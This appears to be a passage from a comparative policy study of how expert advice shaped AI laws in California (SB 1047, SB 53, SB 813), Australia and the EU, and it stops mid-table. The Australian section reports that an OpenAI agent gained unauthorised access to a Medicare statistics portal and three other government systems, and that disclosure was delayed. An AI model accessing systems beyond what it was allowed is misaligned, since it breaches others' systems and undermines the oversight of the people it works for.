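California passed a law on frontier AI models in September 2025, while British ministers were still putting off theirs. A year earlier, the state's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a stricter bill and asked a group of experts for advice. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills to address the risk that a very capable model could cause a catastrophe. Because the bills shared this purpose but used different policy instruments, they offer a rare test of whether the choice of instrument affects a bill's chances of becoming law.

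### The veto of Senate Bill 1047

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of Wiener's later bill for a hearing on 16 July 2025, summarises SB 1047's requirements. Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down, assess whether it could cause critical harm, and hire an outside auditor. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk, which made it partly a restraint measure. If a model caused deaths or serious damage, its developer could have been fined up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or up to 30 per cent for a repeat offence.

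Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he argued that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

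Newsom was willing to accept some binding rules on AI. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) says that he had signed 17 bills on generative AI in the previous 30 days. One bans making digital replicas of dead performers without consent, and another requires large platforms to remove or label deceptive election material. But these laws deal with particular uses of AI, and none could stop a developer from releasing its most valuable product. By the governor's count, California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading generative AI companies, so he has more reason than most politicians to worry about a law that could block such a release.

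On the day of the veto, Newsom asked three people to lead a working group: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, who runs Berkeley's computing college. The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report on 17 June, and Newsom signed a law based partly on it just over three months later. Appointing experts while blocking a bill looks like the delaying tactic that critics of commissions complain about, but if Newsom wanted to delay legislation, he did not delay it for long.

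### What the group recommended

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) set out eight principles in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* and declined to argue for or against any particular bill. They did not number their recommendations, so a researcher has to extract them from the chapters, as with Australia's home insulation commission.

The working group's firmest advice concerned disclosure. It wanted developers to publish more about where their training data comes from, how they manage risks, how they protect their models from theft, how they test them before release, and how people use them afterwards. It wanted a government-run system for reporting incidents, compulsory for developers and optional for users. It also called for legal protection for whistleblowers and a "safe harbour" for outside researchers who test models for dangers. Developers' terms of service often forbid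 such tests, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit.

The group argued for disclosure partly because companies had revealed so little. In a 2024 index, 14 major developers scored an average of 31 per cent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 per cent for openness about their models' effects in use. The group also cited ExxonMobil, whose researchers had projected global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty. The group did not attribute ExxonMobil's motives to AI companies, and some readers of the draft replied that AI companies already publish far more about safety than oil or tobacco companies did.

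Newsom had asked for evidence, and the group answered that this can include simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with past technologies, as well as harm that has already happened. Similarly, nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage.

The group discussed some of the more demanding measures without recommending them. It noted that protecting contractors as well as employees would improve accountability but cost companies more, and left the matter open. It called oversight of models used inside companies critical but proposed no particular rule. It did not recommend a licence, a ban on dangerous releases or a yearly audit. The report mentions public money for research and computing only in a summary of readers' comments on topics outside the group's remit, so it offers almost no advice on promoting AI to compare with its safety advice.

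The experts recommended neither the prescriptive duties nor the ban that Newsom had just vetoed. They may have thought the evidence was too thin to support these measures, or expected another veto, and the report is consistent with either explanation.

### From report to law

Wiener's next bill, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), drew heavily on the report. Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025) says that Wiener tailored the bill to win Newsom's support. The Assembly committee strengthened it in July, but on 5 September Wiener accepted a long list of cuts. The same committee's 11 September analysis, *SB 53* (2025), attributes the cuts to "opposition concerns". Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

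| Measure | Working group, June 2025 | Bill with the July amendments | Bill from 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Publish how the company assesses and reduces risks | Publish them in "specific detail" if revenue exceeds $100 million | Publish the company's general approach if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Incident reporting | Compulsory for developers, optional for users | To the attorney general within 15 days, including thefts of a model that hurt nobody | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, thefts only if they lead to death or injury |
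| Whistleblowers | Protect them, possibly beyond reports of lawbreaking | Employees, contractors, advisers and board members | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Independent checks | Outside evaluation, with a safe harbour for researchers | Yearly audits from 2030 | Describe any use of outside evaluators |
| Models used internally | Oversight, in a form left open | Publish risk assessments | Send the state confidential summaries |

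The committee's description of the bill changed as the text did. In July the committee wrote that the bill incorporated "major provisions and recommendations" of the working group, and in September that it incorporated "some of" the recommendations.

#### Published frameworks

The law requires large developers to publish and follow their own frameworks, but it sets no required level of safety for models. Each developer must explain how it decides that a model could contribute to a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage in one incident, and what it does then. The September version explicitly requires developers to comply with their frameworks, which the July version did not. A developer may weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

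SB 53 requires disclosures about risk management, security and testing, three of the five subjects the working group proposed. It does not require disclosures about training data, which a 2024 law already covers in part, or about how people use the models.

The law differs most clearly from the report in which companies it covers. Bommasani and colleagues warned against thresholds based on a developer's size, because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and possibly dangerous models. But the committee added a revenue threshold in July to spare start-ups, and the September amendments raised it fivefold, to $500 million. A developer above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold has to publish only basic facts about each model, such as its release date and supported languages. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted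 the report's warning when they argued against the bill, and in this case they used the report fairly.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest models. He then signed SB 53, which used the same computing threshold and added a revenue test, so that objection was probably not decisive. The bigger difference is that SB 1047 contained a ban and state-set standards, while SB 53 relies on disclosure. The comparison supports the instrument explanation better than most of the cases so far, because the senator, the governor and the danger were the same. But this is only one pair of bills, and other conditions had also changed. By 2025 Newsom had the backing of experts he had chosen, and a leading developer supported the bill.

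That developer was Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It told the committee that SB 53 would formalise what it and other frontier companies already did, and that without a law, competition could push them to cut back on safety and disclosure. It also preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill.

The group had also wanted officials to be able to change the thresholds as technology advanced. The July version of the bill would have let the attorney general redefine which developers the law covers. Under the final law, the state's technology department recommends updates each year, but only the legislature can adopt them (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

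#### Incident reports

Under the July version, a developer would have had 15 days to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, even if nobody had used the stolen copy to hurt anyone. Under the September version, it has to report the theft only if it results in death or injury. The amendments also removed a duty to tell the state when a model first crosses one of the developer's own danger thresholds.

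The working group's advice partly supports this narrowing. It recommended starting with a tightly defined set of harms so that officials would not be overwhelmed by reports, but it also valued reports of near misses, and the theft of a model that has not yet hurt anyone is close to a near miss. The September version does broaden incident reporting in another way, by extending it to every developer above the computing threshold, whatever its revenue. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert the authorities.

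The law kept the group's basic design, which requires developers to file reports and lets the public do so voluntarily. There is little evidence yet of how this works in practice, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until January 2027.

#### Whistleblowers and internal models

The whistleblower rules follow the group's suggestion that protection should not depend on a company having broken the law. An employee who works on safety can report a "specific and substantial danger" to the attorney general even if no statute forbids the company's conduct. The trade groups thought existing law was enough and called the new wording subjective, since researchers often disagree about what is risky. Dropping contractors leaves out some of the people best placed to notice a problem, such as outside testers hired to attack a company's models, but it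 does not contradict the group's report, which took no position on contractors.

Companies often use a model internally before they release it, so some of the most serious risks may arise before the public knows the model exists. The July version of the bill would have made large developers publish their assessments of these risks. These developers now send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services instead, usually every three months, and the public has no right to see them.

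The trade groups objected even to the confidential summaries. They quoted the working group's advice to be careful about disclosing specific vulnerabilities, but the same passage of the report says that companies can give sensitive commercial information to the government at little risk if officials keep it secure. The summaries are therefore arguably faithful to the report, though weaker than what the July bill proposed.

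#### Penalties

The maximum fine fell from $10 million, for a repeated and knowing violation that endangered life, to $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. But not all the changes favoured companies. The July version would have given a developer that published a document late, without endangering anyone, 30 days to fix a first offence, and fined it at most $10,000 if it did not. The September version has no such grace period, and trade groups complained that a paperwork error could cost $1 million. A court is unlikely to impose that much for a paperwork error, because the fine depends on how serious the violation is.

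### The public computing cluster

SB 53 also contains a measure to promote AI, a public computing cluster called CalCompute that would give researchers and start-ups the computing power needed for large AI models. It came from SB 1047, not from the working group. Its purpose is somewhat mixed, because the committee also expected academics to use it for safety research.

The law provides only for planning the CalCompute cluster. A consortium of 14 people is to design it, estimate the cost and report by 1 January 2027, if the legislature appropriates the money. It is unclear whether the legislature has done so, and until it does, CalCompute's future is undecided.

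Safety was easier to enact than promotion in this case, contrary to the usual expectation. The disclosure rules needed no further vote because companies pay most of the cost, while the cluster would still have to compete with schools and hospitals for state funding.

### Independent audits

The July amendments would have required every large developer to hire an independent auditor at least once a year from 2030. The committee argued that disclosure alone left companies to assess themselves, which it compared to a teacher letting students grade their own exams. It also cited the oil industry, where it thought earlier outside checks could have changed the course of the climate crisis.

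The main objection to requiring audits was practical. Readers of the working group's draft had warned that there were few qualified auditors and no agreed standards, and that evaluators struggled to get access to the models. The committee responded by delaying the requirement until 2030, reasoning that a firm date would encourage people to set up auditing businesses. Without a requirement, an auditing industry may never develop.

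In these audits, the auditor would have checked whether a developer had followed its own protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to check, but not whether the model was safe. The auditor would then have sent the attorney general a summary. The developer would have chosen and paid the auditor. Bommasani and colleagues valued outside evaluators partly because they have no commercial ties to the developer, and treated contractors as a separate, less independent group.

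The audits only partly implemented the working group's advice, although the committee said that they implemented it. Neither version of SB 53 included the group's more concrete proposal, a safe harbour for researchers, so a university researcher who wants to test a model against its developer's wishes is no better protected than before.

The September amendments removed the audits. A developer now only has to describe how it uses third parties and how much they were involved in assessing each new model, so a developer that used none could comply by saying so.

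#### The laws of 2026

California returned to the subject a year later, when Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026 (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) sets up a system of independent verification organisations, outside bodies that assess AI models and systems. Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405) creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

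SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under it, the state's Government Operations Agency will set requirements for the verifiers' expertise, methods and independence, and convene working groups to identify safety standards. AB 1405 should take effect on the same day, the usual date for new California statutes, unless it sets a later date for opening the registry.

The SB 813 framework is voluntary, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. The "new audit requirements" that StateScoop refers to apply to auditors. As of early December 2026, no California law requires developers to have frontier models audited.

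The state Senate passed an earlier version of SB 813 by 31 votes to 7 in January 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 813*. That version had a more ambitious title, which referred to a "California AI Standards and Safety Commission". The final law instead gives the work to an existing agency. This is probably quicker than creating a new body, but the agency has many other duties and may give this one less attention.

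McNerney says the law carries out one of the working group's main recommendations. The claim is reasonable, since the group called third-party assessment essential but never said outright that it should be compulsory. But the group also discussed which companies an assessment policy should cover, which would hardly matter if every company could opt out. The law could be called either an adoption of the group's advice or a diluted version of it, but it is clearly weaker than the audit duty of July 2025.

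Large developers have reasons to support a voluntary system even if they would resist a compulsory one. The working group suggested that companies that can show they follow good practice may face less risk in court, and that public verification could make companies compete on safety. Developers can also decline an assessment that looks expensive or likely to go badly. This weakens the system, because companies with a lot to hide are the least likely to apply.

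The laws may still be a step towards compulsory audits. A state needs to decide who counts as an auditor before it can sensibly require every developer to hire one, and a registry and a set of standards would answer much of the objection that the field is too immature. The legislature could pass an audit requirement in 2028 or 2029 and still meet the original date of 2030, or it could decide that the voluntary system is enough.

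Newsom cited "recent incidents" when he signed the bills, which gives the timing explanation some support. The incidents may well have helped, but the Senate had passed its version of SB 813 by a wide margin months earlier.

Illinois went further in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that requires major frontier developers to have independent audits every year. Many of those developers are based in California, so they may face compulsory audits under Illinois law before California requires any.

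## Australia's mandatory AI guardrails, dropped and revived

Australia's government dropped a set of proposed binding AI rules in December 2025. Eleven months later, after an AI agent broke into a government website, the government announced a narrower set. Ministers were already preparing an AI law before they knew about the break-in, so the case is weaker support for the timing explanation than it first appears.

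### The Expert Group and the ten guardrails

In January 2024, after a public consultation, the government concluded that existing laws did not do enough to prevent harm from AI. The next month it appointed a temporary AI Expert Group of twelve people, mostly academics. Their job was to advise the industry department on testing, transparency and accountability, including options for mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings.

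The group gave its advice to the department, and no separate report with recommendations appears to be public. That September the department published a proposals paper that drew on the group's advice, but the ten guardrails in it were the department's own, and ministers had not committed to them. The experts may have wanted something stricter or milder, so dropping the guardrails was not quite the same as rejecting a commission's recommendations.

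Under the guardrails, organisations would have had to publish a process for holding people accountable, manage risks, secure their systems, check their data, test models, monitor them in use, and ensure that a human could intervene. They would also have had to tell people when AI was involved, let them challenge the results, share information with others in the supply chain, keep records, and certify that they had complied. These duties would have applied to developers of high-risk systems and to organisations using them, such as a bank that screens loan applicants with AI. General-purpose models would also have been covered.

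On the same day, the government published a voluntary standard with ten guardrails. The first nine were nearly identical to the mandatory ones, and the tenth replaced certification with consultation of the people affected. The voluntary version took effect immediately, and in October 2025 the government condensed it into guidance with six practices. The mandatory version never became law. Because the two versions had the same purpose and most of the same content, their different outcomes are unusually clear evidence that whether a measure is binding affects whether it is adopted. However, a government can issue guidance simply by publishing it, and doing so does not show that any company changed its behavior.

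### What the National AI Plan kept

The National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 contained no mandatory guardrails. Ministers did not explicitly reject them, and the plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, does not mention them. But the chapter commits the Australian Government to using established laws as "the foundation for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks". This ruled out a dedicated AI law for the time being, so the guardrails can fairly be described as dropped from that date.

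The government also abandoned the permanent expert advisory body it had funded in its 2024 budget. It did create an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models and advise regulators, and it continued to support AI adoption with guidance, training and grants.

The government argued that most Australian law applies whatever technology a company uses. A Treasury review had found that consumers have the same protections when they buy an AI product as when they buy anything else. The government also argued that regulators know their own industries, and the medicines regulator already oversees AI in medical devices. Where the government found a gap, it could pass a narrow law, as it had for sexual deepfakes. It also had support from the Productivity Commission, its standing economic adviser, which had recommended in August 2025 pausing work on the guardrails until reviews of existing law were finished.

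Critics replied that existing law mostly works after somebody has been hurt, and only if the victim can find out that AI was responsible. The government itself had made part of this argument in January 2024. The argument seems weak for medical devices, which a regulator checks before sale, and much stronger for general-purpose models, which no Australian regulator was responsible for checking before release. Ed Husic, who was industry minister when the department proposed the guardrails, argued for a single AI law after losing his post in 2025.

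The instrument explanation also fits how the plan treated promotion measures. Ministers ruled out a copyright exception that would have let developers train models on Australian works without permission. Like Britain's stalled copyright reform, the exception needed a change in the law and had organised opponents. The explanation fits the advisory body less well. That body would have cost little and bound nobody, but the government dropped it, perhaps because the new institute made it seem unnecessary.

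### The Senate committee's 13 recommendations

The Senate had meanwhile set up a temporary committee on adopting AI, chaired by a senator from the governing Labor Party. Its final report of November 2024 made 13 recommendations, which are easier to code than the Expert Group's advice. The Australian Government (2026) replied in a document dated March 2026, about 16 months later, although the Senate expects an answer within three months.

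The reply grouped the recommendations into themes and described government activity under each. It did not quote the recommendations or state which ones the government accepted, so it can't be used to calculate an acceptance rate. The verdicts below are based on the actions listed in the reply and on later announcements.

| Recommendation | Purpose | Instrument | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
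| 1. A dedicated law on high-risk AI | Safety | Binding duty | Dropped, narrower law since announced |
| 2. Define "high-risk" by principles and examples | Safety | Binding duty | Dropped |
| 3. Cover general-purpose models | Safety | Binding duty | Dropped, partial revival announced |
| 4. More support for Australian AI capability | Promotion | Money | In operation, mostly through existing programmes |
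| 5. Treat AI that affects rights at work as high-risk | Safety | Binding duty | Dropped |
| 6. Apply workplace safety law to AI | Safety | Binding duty | Undecided, under review |
| 7. Consult workers and employers about regulation | Safety | Consultation | In operation |
| 8. Keep consulting creators about copyright | Other | Consultation | In operation |
| 9. Make developers disclose and pay for copyrighted training material | Other | Binding duty | Undecided |
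| 10. Consult on paying creators for AI outputs | Other | Consultation | Undecided |
| 11. A right to ask how an automated decision was made | Safety | Disclosure | Undecided |
| 12. A legal framework and monitor for automated government decisions | Safety | Binding duty | Undecided, in development |
| 13. A coordinated approach to data centres | Mixed | Guidance | Undecided, binding standards announced |

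Seven of the eight safety recommendations needed a change in the law, and none of the seven has been enacted. The eighth required only consultation, which is happening. But four of the seven depended on one decision. Recommendations 2, 3 and 5 concern the details of the law proposed in recommendation 1, so they no longer applied once ministers had decided against that law.

For comparison, the committee made only one clear recommendation to promote AI, which was that the government *continue* increasing its support. In its reply, the government listed as existing support A$362 million in research grants, A$47 million for graduate training and A$17 million for centres that help small firms adopt AI. A new funding round for partnerships between businesses and researchers was due to start in 2026. The AI Safety Institute received A$29.8 million over four years. The government was willing to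 spend on both promotion and safety, but these figures don't show that the committee's advice led it to favour either.

Recommendation 12 repeated advice from an earlier royal commission on the "Robodebt" scheme, in which the government used an automated system to demand money that many welfare recipients did not owe. Ministers accepted that advice in 2023, but in March 2026 officials were still developing the legal framework. On recommendation 11, the government was considering a right for individuals to ask about automated decisions. A weaker requirement will make organisations describe their use of automated decisions in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026. Parliament passed it within days of the committee's report, too soon for the report to have had much influence.

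### The break-in and the rapid review

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and to three other government systems. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), an article on a site that tracks AI incidents, reports that OpenAI became aware of the incident in August but did not tell the government until mid-September, when it sent an email, written with the help of AI, to a public inbox. OpenAI said the access was unintentional and apologised.

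The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor, since the agent did not appear to have obtained anyone's personal details. The government still commissioned a rapid review that month, and on 10 November it published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all. That day Albanese also announced a new AI safety regulator, which would enforce legal duties on frontier AI companies and could impose significant penalties.

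The perfect acceptance rate is not very informative, because none of the reviewers was independent of the government. The prime minister's own department ran the review with the cyber security coordinator, the Office of AI, an intelligence agency, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, which operates the portal that the agent entered. These bodies knew what ministers were planning, and some will have to carry out the recommendations. The government did not publish the findings, and Albanese cited national security as the reason. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the recommendations follow from the findings or whether Services Australia made mistakes of its own.

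Some of the recommendations also require very little of the government. Recommendation 3 is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Recommendation 4 is to explore ways to help companies report incidents and near misses promptly, such as legal protection for those who disclose them. Recommendation 8 is to consider criminal penalties for extreme breaches of regulation, and a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. The government could study these ideas, reject them all, and truthfully report that it had implemented the recommendations. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the proposals contain no reporting rule or start date.

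Ministers promised to make rapid notification of incidents compulsory, whereas the review had recommended only that they consider it. A researcher who relied on the 18 recommendations would miss this difference.

A parliamentary committee with members from both main parties had recommended firmer measures in October. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), it wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report on safety. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training models in Australia. The government's November list includes independent evaluation but neither of these measures.

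### How much the break-in explains

Tama found that commissions created after a crisis had more of their main proposals adopted, and events in Australia seem to fit that finding. In March 2026 the government wrote that the AI Safety Institute "will not be a regulator" and proposed no other AI regulator, but by November it was planning one.

But the government had been moving towards binding rules for months before OpenAI's email. In March it was still working on voluntary principles for data centres, and by July it had decided to legislate. *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules* (Gupta, 2026) describes a plan to make large data centres underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid and use water efficiently. The government also set up the Office of AI to speed up the work. Federal and state leaders discussed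 the plan on 26 August, with legislation due in early 2027 (Prime Minister of Australia, *Meeting of National Cabinet*, 2026). Parliament had also set up its AI committee that month.

The early plans, however, dealt with electricity, water, land and artists' rights, and had little to do with dangerous models. *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care* (Carolino, 2026) reported that the government's AI safety priorities in July were consumer protection, a duty of care for online services, privacy, workplace safety and automated decisions. These were mostly existing projects. The first sign of binding rules on frontier models came in early October, about three weeks after OpenAI's email, when *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (International Business Times, 2026) listed frontier model safety among the subjects of a government consultation.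 Officials may already have been drafting that part, but nothing they had published suggested it.

The break-in probably explains why Australia's AI law is meant to cover frontier safety, but probably not why Australia is getting an AI law at all. Ministers were already preparing a bill for early 2027 and could add to it, much as the British government added AI powers to its cyber security bill. Without the planned Australian bill, the new duties might have come much later.

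The new rules also have fewer opponents than the guardrails did. The 2024 proposals would have applied to Australian banks, hospitals and employers, while the 2026 duties apply to a few frontier developers, most of them foreign and one of them recently embarrassed by its own conduct. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary inquiry that the company would support compulsory incident reporting. The incident made safety rules more urgent at the same time as ministers chose a version that was easier to pass, so it is impossible to separate the two effects from this one case.

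It is also too early to say this case supports the timing explanation, because the bill, the detailed rules and the first penalty are still to come.

### The old guardrails and the new duties

The table matches the 2024 guardrails with the six duties that Bot Mutiny lists from the November announcement.

| Guardrail proposed in 2024 | Closest duty announced in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish an accountability process | Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks |
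| Manage risks | Identify and manage serious risks from models |
| Secure systems and check data | Security controls throughout development and deployment |
| Test models and monitor them in use | Allow independent evaluation |
| Keep a human able to intervene | None |
| Tell people when AI is involved | None |
| Let people challenge the results | None |
| Share information in the supply chain | None |
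| Keep records for outside checks | None |
| Certify compliance | Allow independent evaluation, with no certificate mentioned |
| None | Notify the government of incidents rapidly |
| None | Respond to updated standards and rules |

Half of the guardrails have no counterpart in the new duties, including most of those that protected individuals. A job applicant rejected by an employer's AI system would gain nothing from the new duties, because the government now wants to regulate the companies that build the most advanced models rather than everyone who uses AI for something important.

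In other ways the new version is tougher. None of the ten guardrails specifically covered reporting incidents to the government, which OpenAI failed to do promptly. The 2024 paper also left open who would enforce the rules, while the 2026 plan includes a dedicated regulator. Even so, when reporters asked Albanese whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws, he did not answer directly.

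As of early December 2026, none of the November duties is law. The AI Safety Institute and the Office of AI exist, and businesses can follow the voluntary guidance. The government has promised a regulator, penalties and compulsory reporting in a bill due in 2027, but EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) found no date for introducing it. Accounts differ on how firmly the government has committed to the duties. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the standards "will require" independent evaluation, security controls and incident notification, while Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, describes all six as duties the government would consider. Ministers have agreed only to examine the criminal offence. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, thinks criminal liability is essential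 because AI companies are too rich for fines to deter them.

If Parliament passes all six duties, the guardrails will be best described as revived but diluted, mainly in scope. Putting the duties into practice will then depend partly on staffing. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments, and the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the qualified people were in the plan. The government set the institute's budget, which averages about A$7.5 million a year, when its main job was to monitor and advise. Unless the budget rises, the institute could have very few evaluators to examine the models that companies would be legally required to open to them.

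## Expert groups of the European Union and the United Nations

The European Union already has the kind of law that Australia dropped, with binding duties for organisations that build or use high-risk AI. Work on it began in June 2018, when the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, appointed a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. Several members later described publicly how the group drafted its advice, and their accounts give a rare view of what a commission's advice can lose before publication.

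### The deleted red lines

In April 2019 the group delivered voluntary ethics guidelines for people who develop and use AI, and in June it delivered policy and investment recommendations for governments. Of its 52 members, 23 came from companies such as Google, Airbus and IBM, and only four were experts in ethics. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta also include trade associations and count 26 industry representatives, half the group.

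One of the four was Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. He told Klöver and Fanta that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, they proposed a list that included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, identifying people automatically by their faces, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Industry members then pressed the group to remove the term "red lines" from the document. The final guidelines contain neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable", and treat these subjects as "critical concerns" instead.

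Two other members support this account. Ursula Pachl, of the European consumer organisation BEUC, said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, had made sure the term was removed. Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019) reports that Fanny Hidvegi, of the digital rights group Access Now, also complained that red lines had become mere concerns. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta. In DIGITALEUROPE's statement *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), issued the day the guidelines were published, she had called them a breakthrough because such a diverse group had produced them.

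*The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) gives the fullest defence of the process. Nathalie Smuha coordinated the group for the European Commission but was not a member. She points out that the group adopted the guidelines by consensus, so no faction could impose its views, and that any member could have refused to sign and published a dissent, though nobody did. The guidelines also kept something close to a limit. Under it, developers should not go ahead with a system in its existing form if it involves a conflict between principles that has no ethically acceptable solution. Metzinger (2019) acknowledged this passage in slides for a seminar at the European Parliament, and called the guidelines much better than anything in China or the United States.

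The two accounts are mostly compatible. Three members say that the red lines were removed, and the final text is consistent with that. A consensus rule prevents a faction from imposing its wording, but it also lets a determined faction block wording it opposes. A vote might not have kept the red lines, since half the members represented industry. The lack of dissents is weak evidence of agreement, because Metzinger signed the guidelines and publicly criticised them within days.

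Smuha is more persuasive about the deletion of a section by Metzinger and others on long-term risks, such as AI systems becoming intelligent enough to act independently of people. According to Klöver and Fanta, two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if the section stayed, and only a footnote survived. Smuha recalls that members argued about this until the last hour of their last meeting, and that they often did not divide by employer on such questions. Industry pressure therefore probably explains the removal of the red lines, but not the removal of this section.

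A count of published recommendations would not include either deletion. A researcher who started from the April guidelines would find no proposed bans, and so none that the European Commission had rejected. Such a count also omits ideas that commissioners leave out because they expect ministers to refuse. Here, however, the objections came from inside the group, partly from people whose employers the bans might have affected.

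### What the group recommended in June 2019

Some of the lost material returned less than three months later, in the June report. The European Commission counts 33 recommendations in that report. ALLAI, an organisation that members of the expert group founded, counts more than 100 in *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, presumably because many of the 33 have several parts. The first two on ALLAI's list of the most striking recommendations are a ban on using AI to score individuals on a mass scale and a call to refrain from disproportionate and mass surveillance. The expert group warned that governments might be tempted to "secure society" with a pervasive surveillance system, which it thought could be extremely dangerous (VentureBeat's *EU AI experts urge nations to avoid mass surveillance* (2019)).

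The advice on binding rules was more tentative. Smuha reports that the group wanted the EU to explore regulation for the "critical concerns". For AI that could significantly affect people's lives, the group said the EU should consider requiring records that let others trace what a system did, the possibility of an audit, and oversight before the system goes into use.

The report also gave plenty of advice on promoting AI. Chivot (2019), in *EU AI Recommendations Err By Doubling Down on Ethics*, welcomed the regulatory sandboxes and the plans to keep talented researchers in Europe, but criticised the emphasis on ethics. Access Now, by contrast, objected that Europe needed safeguards, red lines and enforcement rather than more AI in every sector.

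The table tracks six items from the report. The investment target originated with the European Commission, which set it in April 2018, before the group existed. The target was more than €20 billion a year in the decade after 2020, including private money.

| Recommendation | Purpose and instrument | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban mass scoring of individuals | Restraint, ban | Enacted as a ban on social scoring, in force since February 2025 |
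| Refrain from mass surveillance | Restraint, voluntary guidance | Partly enacted, as a ban on some uses of facial recognition |
| Consider compulsory records, audits and prior oversight for AI with a large impact | Safety, binding duty | Enacted, but postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Regulatory sandboxes | Promotion, binding duty | Enacted, but deadline postponed to August 2027 |
| 720 university chairs in AI ethics | Safety, money | Probably dropped |
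| More than €20 billion a year of investment in AI | Promotion, money | Undecided, since the target runs to 2030 |

The two recommendations about money differ in purpose, and the one for promoting AI had much better prospects. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another ethicist in the group, complain that the European Commission ignored the proposed chairs, one for each major European university. The cost can hardly have been decisive. At €150,000 a year each, 720 chairs would cost €108 million, or about half of 1 per cent of €20 billion. This only weakly supports the explanation that purpose mattered, because the recommendations also differed in other ways. The investment target had official backing before the experts met and binds nobody to pay, whereas the chairs would have needed permanent funding at hundreds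 of universities, most of which depend on national governments.

### From advice to the AI Act

For a while, the group's advice seemed to have little effect. The European Commission published a White Paper on AI in February 2020, and Metzinger and Coeckelbergh wrote two months later that it had mostly ignored the group's detailed proposals. Members had to learn about the White Paper from the press. The two ethicists approved of its main safety proposal, to check high-risk AI before companies could sell it in Europe. But they thought that defining "high-risk" by sector would let dangerous products through, because software designed for one sector easily moves to another.

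The EU adopted the AI Act on 13 June 2024, 13 days before the fifth anniversary of the group's recommendations. A researcher who checked in 2020 would have concluded that the EU had ignored them, and one who counted only the first five years would have found the law enacted but not yet in force.

The Act classifies AI mainly by use. It bans some practices and puts duties on high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, these systems include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps a bank decide who gets a loan. This approach partly meets the ethicists' objection to sectors. The Act also goes further than the group, which had only asked the EU to consider compulsory oversight. Boing Boing had found the group's proposed limits on AI that tracks people's emotions "maddeningly vague". The Act bans such systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety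 reasons.

The Act also deals with three of the four subjects that Metzinger and Bergmann had wanted to rule out:

| Proposed red line | Guidelines, April 2019 | AI Act, June 2024 |
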